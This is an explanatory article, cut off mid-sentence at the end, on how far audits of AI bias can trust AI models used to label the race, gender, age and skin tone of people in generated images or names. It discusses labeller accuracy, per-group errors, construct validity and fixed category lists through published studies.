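# Using AI to label race, gender and age in audits of other AI models: how far the results can be trusted

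## How AI models come to label race, gender and age in audits

An audit of an AI model for demographic bias compares how the model treats or depicts different groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and White applicants. Race, gender and age are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which discrimination law or policy forbids unequal treatment. The auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, but very often nobody has recorded this. The people in a generated picture do not exist, and a chatbot's list of names does not include each person's race. Auditors therefore commonly use a second AI model, or a statistical tool, to assign the groups. This second model or tool is called the labeller, and the model under test is the audited model. The audit's result depends on both, so learning about one from the result requires knowing something about the other.

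### One audit from prompt to score

Gupta and Brown (2026) ran a very common kind of audit in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. They tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written prompts. Their prompts, such as "a photo of a CEO", name an occupation but don't specify gender. They wrote five prompts for each of 20 occupations and had each model produce 20 pictures per prompt. That makes 100 pictures per occupation from each model, and 8,000 in all.

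DeepFace, a free software library for analysing faces, then labelled each of the 8,000 pictures Man or Woman. It labelled 76.4% of them Man. For "scientist", that share ranged from 82% to 99%, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion.

To measure bias from a count, an auditor has to compare it with a target, and Gupta and Brown used two. Their stereotype score is the distance between the male percentage and 50. Their amplification gap is the percentage of women in the pictures minus the percentage of women in that job in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The choice of target can change the result. Women are 31% of American chief executives, so a model that drew 31 women in 100 CEO pictures would have an amplification gap of zero but a stereotype score of 19. For scientists, 48% of whom are women, both measures show a large imbalance, with an amplification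 gap between −30 and −47 points. Setting the workforce target also takes some judgement. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown averaged janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%) and got 46%.

Everything after the labelling step is arithmetic, so the results depend on how accurate the labels are. Gupta and Brown checked 50 pictures, and the one of them who did the checking agreed with DeepFace on 48. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. At least 30 of the 80 combinations of occupation and model had no pictures checked. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain their headline figure. That seems right, because DeepFace would have to label more than half of the women as men to turn an even split into 76.4% male. The argument is much weaker for the 16 combinations within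 ten percentage points of an even split, which they flag. It does not apply to race. They also report that 59.1% of the pictures show White people, 9.7% Black people and 0.7% Indian people, but their 50-picture check covered only gender.

### The labellers

DeepFace is a trained face classifier. Its developers train a network on labeled photographs to reproduce those labels on new faces. The network gives each category a probability, and the classifier picks the most probable one. The best-known example in this field is FairFace, which is the name of both a classifier and the photographs used to train it. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) reports that the data set has 108,501 images, which several human annotators labeled using seven race groups, two genders and nine age bands. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*,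 ran the classifier on 56,000 faces from eight text-to-image models. When they tested it on a standard research set of face photographs, it got gender right 97% of the time and race 90%. DeepFace is less accurate on race, at 68% on the FairFace photographs, according to figures that Dominguez-Catena, Galar and Paternain cite in *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026). That makes it a poor basis for the racial shares in the Stable Diffusion audit.

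OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with captions, so that a picture and a fitting phrase end up close together in one numerical space. To label gender, the auditor writes "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and uses whichever phrase is closer to the picture as the label. This method needs no labelled faces, and any phrase can serve as a category. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP labels 95.3% of generated faces correctly on race and 99.9% on gender. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found accuracy of 71.4% on race, 87.2% on sex and 37.9% on age, also on generated pictures.

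The two tests probably disagree partly because they used different reference labels, the labels treated as correct when checking a labeller. The test with the higher figures used pictures made from prompts that named a group ("a group of three Black women") and treated the prompt's wording as correct. Such pictures may well be easy to label. Luo and colleagues had ten trained annotators judge 1,000 pictures spread across races, sexes and age groups. An accuracy figure from one test may not hold for other pictures or other reference labels.

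An auditor can label the people in pictures by questioning a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. For DALL-Eval, an early example from 2023, Cho, Zala and Bansal asked a model called BLIP-2 "the person looks like a male or a female?" (*Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*). Its answers matched a human expert's on 99.2% of generated pictures, excluding those where the expert found gender impossible to tell. They matched 82.38% of the gender labels in Adience, an existing face data set. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave a newer model, InternVL2-8B, three possible answers: female, male, or unclear. They first cut each person out of the picture, because the model might otherwise guess gender from the surroundings. The model made one mistake on 229 single-person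 images with human labels.

Some audits have no pictures to label. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), for instance, checks whether the scholars whose papers language models recommend match the real distribution of gender, race and country. Name-based tools can label data of this kind. Genderize.io looks up how often a first name belongs to women and to men across many countries. WRU estimates race by combining the racial make-up of people with a given surname in the US census with that of the person's neighbourhood, a method known as BISG. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several such tools on North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The best version of WRU was right for 74.1% of the voters it labelled.

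The newest option is to give the name to a general language model and ask for a category. According to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), the main advantage is that a language model may not need a new set of labelled names for each population and set of categories, as classifiers trained on names do. In the North Carolina test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 78.6% of the voters it labelled, a little better than WRU, but it left about one voter in eleven without a label. In other audits, a captioning model describes the picture, and the auditor takes the gender from the words of the caption.

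### Why auditors do not just ask people

Auditors use AI for labelling partly because there can be so many people to label. Girrbach and colleagues generated 3.2 million pictures, in which their software found about 5.7 million people. At five seconds each, a human would need nearly 8,000 hours to label them. AI labelling is also cheap. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in total fees to label roughly 40,000 names with each of their commercial language models. At such prices, auditors don't need to keep an audit small to save money on labelling.

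Self-reported labels are also often unavailable. A generated person has no identity to report, and most records of real people don't include how they identify. North Carolina is one of the few US states that include self-reported race in their voter files. In some fields, the law restricts collecting this information. US credit rules, for example, bar most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants about their race, even though those lenders may still have to show that they do not discriminate.

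### How common the method is, and what it takes as fair

*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 38 methods that papers at leading conferences used between 2023 and 2025 to measure gender bias in text-to-image models. In 28 of them, the auditor assigns a gender to the people in the picture and then compares the shares. Two of those 28 rely on human annotators alone. The other 26 use a model: eight use a captioning or question-answering model, seven use CLIP, three use FairFace, and the rest use other classifiers. The remaining ten methods don't count genders. They examine a picture's internal numerical representation or later effects, such as how often a safety filter flags pictures of women. The catalogue doesn't cover the whole field, but it leaves little doubt that using a model to assign gender is the standard procedure.

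It also shows that four of the 28 methods compare the generated shares with real-world proportions. Most of the others compare the female share with the male share or with a uniform distribution, so an even split counts as unbiased, whether or not the auditors argue for that standard.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, found two targets in use, equal shares and real-world shares, both "largely undefended". Smith and colleagues also looked for studies that set a limit on how far a model may stray from the target before it fails, and they name two clear examples. Without such a limit, nobody has to ask whether the labeller is accurate enough to tell a pass from a fail. They mention one earlier audit that used a band of 5% around US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell inside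 it. With a band that narrow, labelling errors alone could decide which occupations pass.

### A current pipeline: BiasIG

BiasIG, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues, automates the whole procedure. Its 47,040 prompts cover occupations, personal characteristics and social relations. Some leave the protected attribute open ("a nurse") and some specify it ("a male nurse"). Luo and colleagues ran it on eight text-to-image models, generating eight pictures per prompt.

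The labeller is Mini-InternVL-4B 1.5, a small vision-language model given extra training on FairFace. It answers questions about the sex, race and age of the main person in each picture. If it returns "unknown" or finds nobody, the pipeline clears the conversation and tries again, then discards the picture if that also fails. The remaining labels are used to calculate each group's share of the pictures for each prompt. The target shares come from US labour statistics for occupations and from world population figures for everything else.

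For prompts that leave the attribute open, the score is a rescaled cosine similarity. Write the generated shares as a vector $p$ and the target shares as a vector $q$. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|} + 1\right)$$

and a higher score means less bias. The scale is more forgiving than it looks. Take a model that draws 10% women where the target is 48%. Its score is 0.90. Shares cannot be negative, so the cosine cannot drop below zero, and even a model that draws only men for an all-female occupation would score 0.5. On a scale of 100 the eight models scored between 82.35 and 89.32. If seven points separate the best from the worst, fairly small labelling errors might reorder the ranking.

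Luo and colleagues checked their labels far more thoroughly than most. On the 1,000 pictures with human annotation, their labeller's accuracy was 100% for sex, 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age. Before the extra training, the same model's accuracy for race was only 74.3%. They do not report accuracy for each race, sex or age group separately.

### Overall accuracy and per-group accuracy

A confusion matrix is a table that shows those differences by giving the share of each true group that receives each label. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 pictures.

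| True group | Pictures | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Black | 100 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Asian | 100 | 8% | 2% | 90% |

The diagonal holds the per-group accuracy, the share of each group's members whom the labeller labels correctly: 98%, 75% and 90%. Overall accuracy is the average of these figures, weighted by the size of each group:

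$$0.8 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 75\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 94.9\%$$

An auditor who published only the 94.9% overall accuracy would sound careful, even though a quarter of the Black people in the pictures had the wrong label. The large group dominates the average, so the same labeller's overall accuracy drops to 87.7% when each group has equal numbers. The rows also show that most of the mislabelled Black faces were labelled White, which matters a great deal when an audit counts the people in each group.

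On its own benchmark, the classifier FairFace labels race correctly for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of non-White faces, according to figures in *Unmasking LAION-5B*. If nine in ten faces in an audit were White, its overall accuracy would be about 92%. The 75.4% is an average over several groups. Wei and colleagues found FairFace so much weaker on Latino and Indian faces that they stopped reporting those groups separately.

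A high enough overall accuracy limits how much worse the labeller can do on one group than on the others. Suppose each of BiasIG's four race groups supplied 250 of the 1,000 test pictures. The tuned labeller's accuracy of 98.6% means 14 errors, and if all 14 fell on one group, 94.4% of that group's labels would still be right. The untrained version's accuracy of 74.3% means 257 errors, enough to mislabel an entire group. So the tuned labeller is probably fine for all four groups, at least on pictures like those in the test.

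Accuracy is only part of what a reader needs to know before trusting a labelled count. There are four questions to put to any audit of this kind:

1. What does the label mean? A voter's own answer about race and a classifier's verdict on a generated face are not measurements of the same thing.
2. Which categories does the labeller allow? BiasIG has no Latino category, and DeepFace must call everyone a man or a woman.
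3. How do the labeller's errors change the result? They can shrink a gap between groups, widen it or leave it alone, depending on who gets mislabelled as what.
4. Do the labeller and the audited model make the same mistakes? CLIP supplies the text encoder in many image generators, as Smith and colleagues note, and it is also one of the most popular tools for labelling what those generators draw.

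## What a label can refer to: identity, perception or appearance

The label "Black" is a self-description in North Carolina's voter file, but in FairFace's output it is a prediction of what human annotators would have called the face. An auditor who treats the two as interchangeable assumes that people describe themselves as strangers would, which is often true but not for everyone.

### Four things a label may stand for

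Self-reported identity is what a person says about their own race, gender or age. A perceived attribute is the race, gender or age that observers assign to that person. Visible presentation covers clothing, hair and other features that anyone can describe without deciding which group the person belongs to. A physical measurement records a quantity, such as skin colour.

Identity, perception and appearance can each give a different label for the same person. For example, someone might identify as non-binary, have short hair and wear a suit, and be taken for a man by nine strangers in ten. "Non-binary" is then correct for identity, "man" for perception, and "short hair, suit" for appearance. DeepFace can only return Man or Woman, and would probably return Man, which is right about perception and wrong about identity.

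Official records mix these meanings too. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) examines the data behind the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The data list each defendant's race, but Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who analysed them, did not know how the county had determined it. Police records can rely on self-identification, other state records or an officer's impression, and the race recorded for one person can change between records within a single jurisdiction.

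A mismatch between identity and perception limits a labeller's measured accuracy. Suppose strangers' impressions agree with self-report for 950 people out of 1,000. A labeller that reproduced those impressions perfectly would score 100% against strangers' labels and 95% against self-report, and more training on strangers' labels could not close the gap. All 50 errors against self-report would involve people whom strangers misread, such as some transgender or mixed-race people.

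A label for a generated face can describe only how viewers perceive the face, what it is wearing, or the colour of the pixels, because the face has no identity to report and no skin to measure.

### Construct validity

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept that its users say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea into research on fair algorithms. One of its examples is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Its developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest, so a tool could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who reoffends.

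Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI and separate four levels. For a race label on a generated picture, they would look something like this:

1. The background concept is race, with all its competing meanings.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, such as "the race that most American adults would ascribe to the person shown".
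3. The instrument is the labelling model together with its instructions.
4. The measurements are the labels, and the shares that the auditor calculates from them.

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often start measuring a broad concept, such as race, without first specifying what they mean by it. Readers then cannot tell whether a disagreement is about what race means or about how well the model labels it.

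*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most audits to specifying the second level, perception. The audit generated 45,000 pictures with three models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the "apparent race/ethnicity" of each person. The word "apparent" makes it clear that the label refers to perceived race, but not whose perception counts.

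Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of construct validity and treat each as a matter of degree. An auditor can use each kind to ask a different question about a race, gender or age label.

| Kind of validity | Question for a race label on a generated picture |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible to someone who browses the pictures? |
| Content | Has the auditor chosen one meaning of race, and does the labeller use the features that matter for it and ignore the rest, such as the background? |
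| Convergent | Do the labels agree with those from another method that has passed its own checks? |
| Discriminant | Do the labels avoid tracking something else, such as how brightly the face is lit? |
| Predictive | Do the labels predict related facts that the labeller never saw? |
| Hypothesis | Do the labels bear out what researchers already know, such as that many image models mostly draw White people when the prompt names no race? |
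| Consequential | What happens once people act on the labels? |

To test convergent validity, two members of the Mucher team labelled 300 of the pictures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. Gemini therefore agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, although the Hispanic category was difficult for both the people and Gemini. This is decent evidence that the labels track perceived race, provided that the two researchers see faces roughly as the wider audience does. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated can give a false sense of security.

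Some of the prompts gave a surname that Gemini did not see, which allows a rough check of predictive validity. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", the labels came close to the racial make-up that the US census reports for people with those names. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, was below 0.1 for all three image models. A poor match is harder to interpret because either the image model or the labeller could be the cause. For example, the labels show too few Black people for surnames that are more common among Black Americans.

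Discriminant validity is harder to judge from this audit. Gemini labelled most of the darkest faces Black. Some link between skin colour and the race label is expected, because viewers also use skin colour when they judge race. But if the same face got a different race label in dimmer light, the label would partly measure lighting.

If a developer adjusts an image model until a target share of its faces are labelled Asian, the model may learn to produce whatever faces the labeller labels as Asian, whether or not viewers would agree.

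Consistent labels aren't necessarily valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the framework to language models used as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity, so a labeller that gives the same wrong answer every time is reliable but not valid. A good score on a labelled data set doesn't establish validity either. Wallach and colleagues hold that validity depends on the context and needs checking again in each new one. For example, FairFace's accuracy on photographs is no evidence that the annotators meant the same thing by "race" as the auditor does.

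### Do generated people have a race or a gender?

A more basic objection to labelling generated pictures is that they don't show real people who could confirm or reject the labels. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias* (2023) that the fictional people in such pictures "have no inherent gender or ethnicity". Mucher and colleagues likewise write that race has "no possible ground truth", especially for generated images. On this view, a label cannot be right or wrong, and the share of women that an auditor calculates from the labels doesn't measure anything.

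The argument is correct about identity, but an audit of pictures doesn't need identity. Luccioni and colleagues add that the pictures contain features that viewers interpret as social markers. Mucher and colleagues imagine a third-grader who asks for a picture of a lawyer six times and gets a White man every time. Anything she learns about lawyers from these pictures comes from how the men look, and, as with cartoon characters, it doesn't matter that they don't exist.

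Perception can matter in the same way when the people are real. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) describes a woman or non-binary researcher who walks into a conference room that seems to be full of men. The researcher's experience of being the only person there who isn't a man is real even if they have guessed somebody's gender wrong.

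*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) showed people six faces, either from the image model SDXL or from a version of it modified to be more inclusive, then questioned them. It reported that the faces influenced viewers' gender stereotypes.

The reply works, but if the harm depends on how viewers perceive people, the reference labels have to come from viewers. Many of the reference labels in use come from other sources.

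The CLIP test that took its reference labels from the prompts is one example. A picture generated from the prompt "a Black woman" may not look like a Black woman to viewers, and in that case the prompt is the wrong reference.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compares each generated face with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender, and assigns it to the group whose faces are most similar. This method can only approximate perceived identity, as the paper acknowledges. Because the database uses self-reported labels, anyone in it whom strangers would place in another group slightly skews the comparison. The effect is probably small for most groups, but asking viewers would avoid it.

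*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, states that words such as "Black" and "Men" refer to the classifier's output, not to anyone's identity. That is candid, but it leaves open whether the outputs match what viewers see, and a count of them is of interest only if they do.

Human annotators can supply the right kind of reference, and their disagreement is worth keeping. In *A Friendly Face* (2023), three annotators judged the gender, skin colour and age of the people in generated pictures. For gender they could answer "gender neutral" or "no gender information available", and the other two traits had similar options. The study averaged the answers. If two annotators chose darker skin (+1) and one chose in-between (0), the picture scored 0.67, which preserves the disagreement that a majority vote for "darker" would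 hide. However, the three annotators were also the paper's authors. An auditor who wants to know how pictures affect the public should ask a larger group that resembles that public.

### Matching the label to the harm

The right meaning for a label depends on the harm that the auditor suspects.

| Suspected harm | What the label should stand for | Where reference labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures teach viewers a stereotype | Perceived attribute | People who resemble the viewers |
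| A service works worse for one group of its users | Self-reported identity | The users themselves |
| Face software fails more often on dark skin | Skin colour | A calibrated instrument |

Dong and Wang take a similar pair of examples from Hanna and colleagues, in which perceived race matters for racial profiling and self-identified race matters for public health statistics. Some audits need both. If loan officers turn down applicants who look Black to them, perceived race explains the decisions. But the auditor has to know how applicants identify to find out whether people who identify as Black get fewer loans.

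Researchers disagree about when, if ever, auditors should infer gender. Jacobs and Wallach prefer self-report and consider inferring race or gender likely to do harm, even after careful validation. Dong and Wang separate the legitimacy of a gender prediction from its validity as a measurement. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they conclude that every gender prediction does so to some degree. They argue that predictions can still validly measure discrimination against women and femininity, which is often based on perceived gender, but not discrimination against transgender and non-binary people, whom predictions tend to misclassify or leave out. They advise inferring gender only where it helps to fight discrimination and no other reasonable method would do.

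This rule seems easiest to apply to generated pictures, because they show no real person who could be misgendered or asked their gender. A man-or-woman count could still reinforce the idea that everyone is visibly one or the other. An auditor who reports 40% women should at least not present the figure as a finding about gender diversity in general.

### Assigning the group instead of inferring it

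When real users are involved, an auditor can sometimes assign the group instead of inferring it. In a 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications under different names, and applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers had chosen the names, so they knew which group each application was meant to suggest.

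Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, did the same with OpenAI's chatbots. They took the first message of real conversations and generated responses to it under different user names, for example by including "My name is Ashley" in a stored profile. They used 30 names to compare women with men, and another 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users. The request stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the responses must come from the name.

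This removes the error of putting a user in the wrong group, but the experiment then measures only how the chatbot responds to the associations of a name. It does not measure how well the chatbot serves women who use it, because groups of users may also differ in what they ask and how they write. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that names signal race, gender and age to varying extents.

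This design still used a labelling model, GPT-4o, which read pairs of responses and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. In early versions, the researchers told it which response had gone to whom, and it flagged nearly any difference. When they swapped the two groups, it often flagged the same pair again, contradicting its first judgment. They then hid the groups and had GPT-4o work out which response would fit which stereotype.

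Their score also allows for chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests engineering projects half the time and teaching projects half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering. In another quarter it is the other way round. The score subtracts the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes,

$$H = H_{\text{forward}} - H_{\text{reverse}}$$

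so this chatbot correctly gets zero. On random English requests, every model scored below 0.1% for gender. On requests to write a story, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2%.

These figures are based on GPT-4o's judgements, which Eloundou and colleagues compared with the average ratings of crowd workers. For gender, they used 50 pairs of responses to publicly available prompts. They ran similar tests for race, with raters from both of the racial groups being compared.

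| Type of stereotype | Correlation with average human rating | Same direction as humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian–White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black–White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic–White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The human ratings are a suitable reference here because the raters judged what GPT-4o was supposed to judge, which was whether a pair of responses looks like a harmful stereotype. With 50 pairs, the true correlation for gender could plausibly lie between about 0.77 and 0.92. The researchers also picked pairs from across the whole range of scores, whereas nearly all ordinary pairs score close to zero, where the correlation would probably be lower. The gender results still look sound, but the Hispanic results are too weak to support much of a conclusion in either direction.

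### Clothes and clusters

Two studies from 2023 tried to measure bias in generated pictures without deciding anyone's gender or race. The image models they tested are long out of date, but the methods are still instructive.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, argued that nobody should determine a person's gender from appearance alone. They put the gender in the prompt, as in "A woman sitting at a table" and "A man sitting at a table", and recorded what the person was wearing. They used 16 such situations and 15 items of clothing, from boots to ties. For each item $j$, they calculated the share of pictures that contained it, $f_{\text{woman},j}$ and $f_{\text{man},j}$. The score is the average absolute difference over the $n$ items:

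$$\text{GEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| f_{\text{woman},j} - f_{\text{man},j} \right|$$

For example, if the only items were dresses (in 30% of the women's pictures and none of the men's), ties (2% and 22%) and hats (10% of both), the score would be (0.30 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. A score of zero would mean each item appears equally often in pictures of women and men. Of the three models in the study, DALL-E 2 had the score closest to zero.

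Annotators can tell whether a picture contains a tie by looking at it, which is much easier than deciding whether it shows a man. But CLIP's similarity scores were a poor way to detect ties. Zhang and colleagues instead trained small classifiers on CLIP's representations of captions and applied them to its representations of pictures. These classifiers agreed with the human annotators better than the similarity scores did.

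The measure shows how differently a model draws women and men when the prompt asks for them, but not how often it draws a woman when asked for a CEO. Counting dresses or long hair in the CEO pictures would be a crude way to find out, and Dong and Wang point out that using long hair as a stand-in for femininity is itself a way of predicting gender.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues combined 17 ethnicity phrases with four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person") to make 68 prompts. They generated 2,040 pictures from these prompts and used an algorithm to sort them into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then generated pictures for 146 occupations and assigned each picture to the nearest cluster. The largest cluster, which held mostly pictures from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender, received 40.1% of the occupation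 pictures.

A cluster is not an identity label, and one prominent cluster contained pictures from both "woman" and "non-binary" prompts. But to compare the models with the US workforce, the study had to add up the clusters in which the word "woman" was prominent. In the fifth of occupations closest to an even gender split, women hold 47.1% of the jobs, while the "woman" clusters contained 32.2% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6.0% of those from DALL-E 2. Used this way, the clusters function much like gender labels, as Dong and Wang warn that they can. Hanna and colleagues raised the same problem in 2019, writing that people will read race-like clusters as race. Treating clusters as gender labels hardly affects the finding for DALL-E 2, because the gap is so wide, but it would matter for a difference of a few percentage points.

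*Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) later extended clustering with a system that finds its own criteria for grouping pictures, so it can reveal biases that nobody thought to look for. Its results matched human judgments of the direction of a bias 72.3% of the time, which makes it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Luna and colleagues' catalogue shows that most auditors have continued to assign gender.

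### Measuring skin colour

Skin colour is a physical quantity, so labelling it seems to avoid the arguments about race. Hanna and colleagues note that *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face classifiers, used skin tone because racial labels are unstable.

Many auditors have used one of two skin-tone scales. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by its reaction to ultraviolet light, and it distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. The Monk scale has ten steps and covers dark skin better. A program can place a picture on the Monk scale by averaging the colour of the skin pixels and choosing the nearest step. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the steps are unevenly spaced in the colour space that such programs use. Steps 5 and 6 cover so much of that space that a program will choose one of them for many faces that belong on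 other steps, and strong or dim lighting makes this worse.

According to Jin and colleagues, practitioners usually accept an error of one step in either direction. This is generous, because a program that picked steps at random would pass 28% of the time if the true tones were spread evenly over the ten steps. An error of one step can also change the result of an audit. *INFELM* counts steps 3 and 4 as one group and steps 5 and 6 as the next, so a face at step 4 that is labeled 5 passes the accuracy check but is counted in the wrong group.

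A continuous measure avoids the steps. CIELAB is a system of colour coordinates that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976 to approximate how people perceive differences in colour. $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. $a^*$ runs from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. A common summary is the individual typology angle, which *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) traces to dermatology and cosmetics:

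$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

The formula leaves out $a^*$, so it cannot separate reddish skin from yellowish skin, as *TrustSkin* (2025) notes. For example, two skin colours with $L^* = 60$ and $b^* = 18$ both have a typology angle of 29°, even if one has $a^* = 8$ and the other has $a^* = 16$. Their hue angles, $\arctan(b^*/a^*)$, are 66° and 48°. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) proposed reporting lightness and hue together for this reason, and Mucher and colleagues use both.

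Their results show that measuring skin colour can reveal differences that a count of Black faces would miss. Among the faces that Gemini labelled Black, average skin lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. But dim lighting in a model's images would also lower these values, and Mucher and colleagues list lighting and shadows among the limits of their method.

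Researchers can control the light when they measure a real person's skin tone. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) used a calibrated hand-held sensor to measure a seven-square-millimetre patch of skin under standard conditions. A generated face's skin tone can be measured only from the image's pixels. Viewers allow for lighting, so they may see a light-skinned person at dusk where the measuring program records a dark value. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* normalizes the colours of its pictures before measuring skin tone, which should help more with an overall colour cast than with a shadow across a cheek.

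*INFELM* handles lighting differently, in a way that changes what its label means. Jin and colleagues first trained a network to sort synthetic faces into six groups by geographic origin, such as European, African and South Asian. They then combined information about face shape from this network with the colour of the skin pixels, which raised the precision of the skin-tone labels by at least 16%. The resulting label depends partly on whether a face has facial features that the network associates with Africa or Europe. It may well match human annotators' labels better, since such features can influence annotators too. But it no longer measures skin colour alone, so an auditor who chose skin tone to avoid guessing race would still be relying partly on a guess about race.

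## Fixed lists of categories

A labeller can assign only the categories on its list. Anyone who fits none of them is counted in another group, labelled "other", or left unlabelled.

In the North Carolina voter test, Pipal and colleagues included 2,000 voters who had described themselves as American Indian, multiracial or of some "other" race. The name-based tools cannot return any of those answers, so the labels they gave these voters were wrong. Working from surnames alone, WRU labelled 67% of them White, 13% Asian, 10% Hispanic and 5% Black. When it also used the racial make-up of each voter's county, the labels of hundreds of voters changed, with the White share falling to 44% and the Black share rising to 23%.

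The published accuracy figures leave these voters out. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 78.6% covers only voters who called themselves White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. When the other 2,000 voters are included, its accuracy drops to about 72%.

Of the 2,000 voters, 14% were multiracial. A single label cannot record that someone has one Black parent and one White parent, so the tool counts that person as only Black or only White.

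A short list also limits which disparities an audit can find. Suppose a face-unlocking service fails for 3% of White users, 2% of East Asian users and 14% of Southeast Asian users. If an auditor uses a single Asian category, and 90% of the users in it are East Asian and 10% Southeast Asian, the auditor would find a failure rate of 3.2% for Asian users and conclude that the service works about as well for them as for White users.

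### The University of Virginia audit

Mucher and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, compared generated pictures with census figures, so their audit shows how a fixed list of categories affects such a comparison. They tested three text-to-image models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from the German start-up Black Forest Labs. Their 150 prompts named 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, with each surname chosen because it was common in some racial group. Every prompt specified the style of a standard ID photo, with one person looking at the camera. Each model generated 100 pictures per prompt.

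Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to make a forced choice, assigning each person to exactly one of five categories (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other) with no option to decline. (In less controlled pictures, forced choices also produce guesses about figures with no visible face.) For each prompt, the team measured the total variation distance between the labels and the census figures, where 0 is a perfect match.

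| Prompts naming | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| An occupation | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| A surname | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

All three models drew fewer Black people than the census figures imply. Imagen drew too few on every prompt where the census share of Black people is above 5%, and Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 pictures Black. Flux and Imagen drew too many White people. Stable Diffusion drew too few, and it drew too many Asian people for prompts such as "a CEO" and "an actor".

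The team also used the labels to measure how similar the faces within each group were. In all three models, pictures labelled Black were more alike than pictures in the other groups. This could reflect a stereotype in the image models, but a labeller that applied "Black" only to faces close to one typical look would also produce a group of similar faces, whatever the image models drew.

### Kappa and the Hispanic category

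The kappas from the team's check of 300 pictures, 0.786 between two people and 0.715 with Gemini, cover all the categories together. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two labellers would reach by chance if each used the categories as often as they did but assigned them at random:

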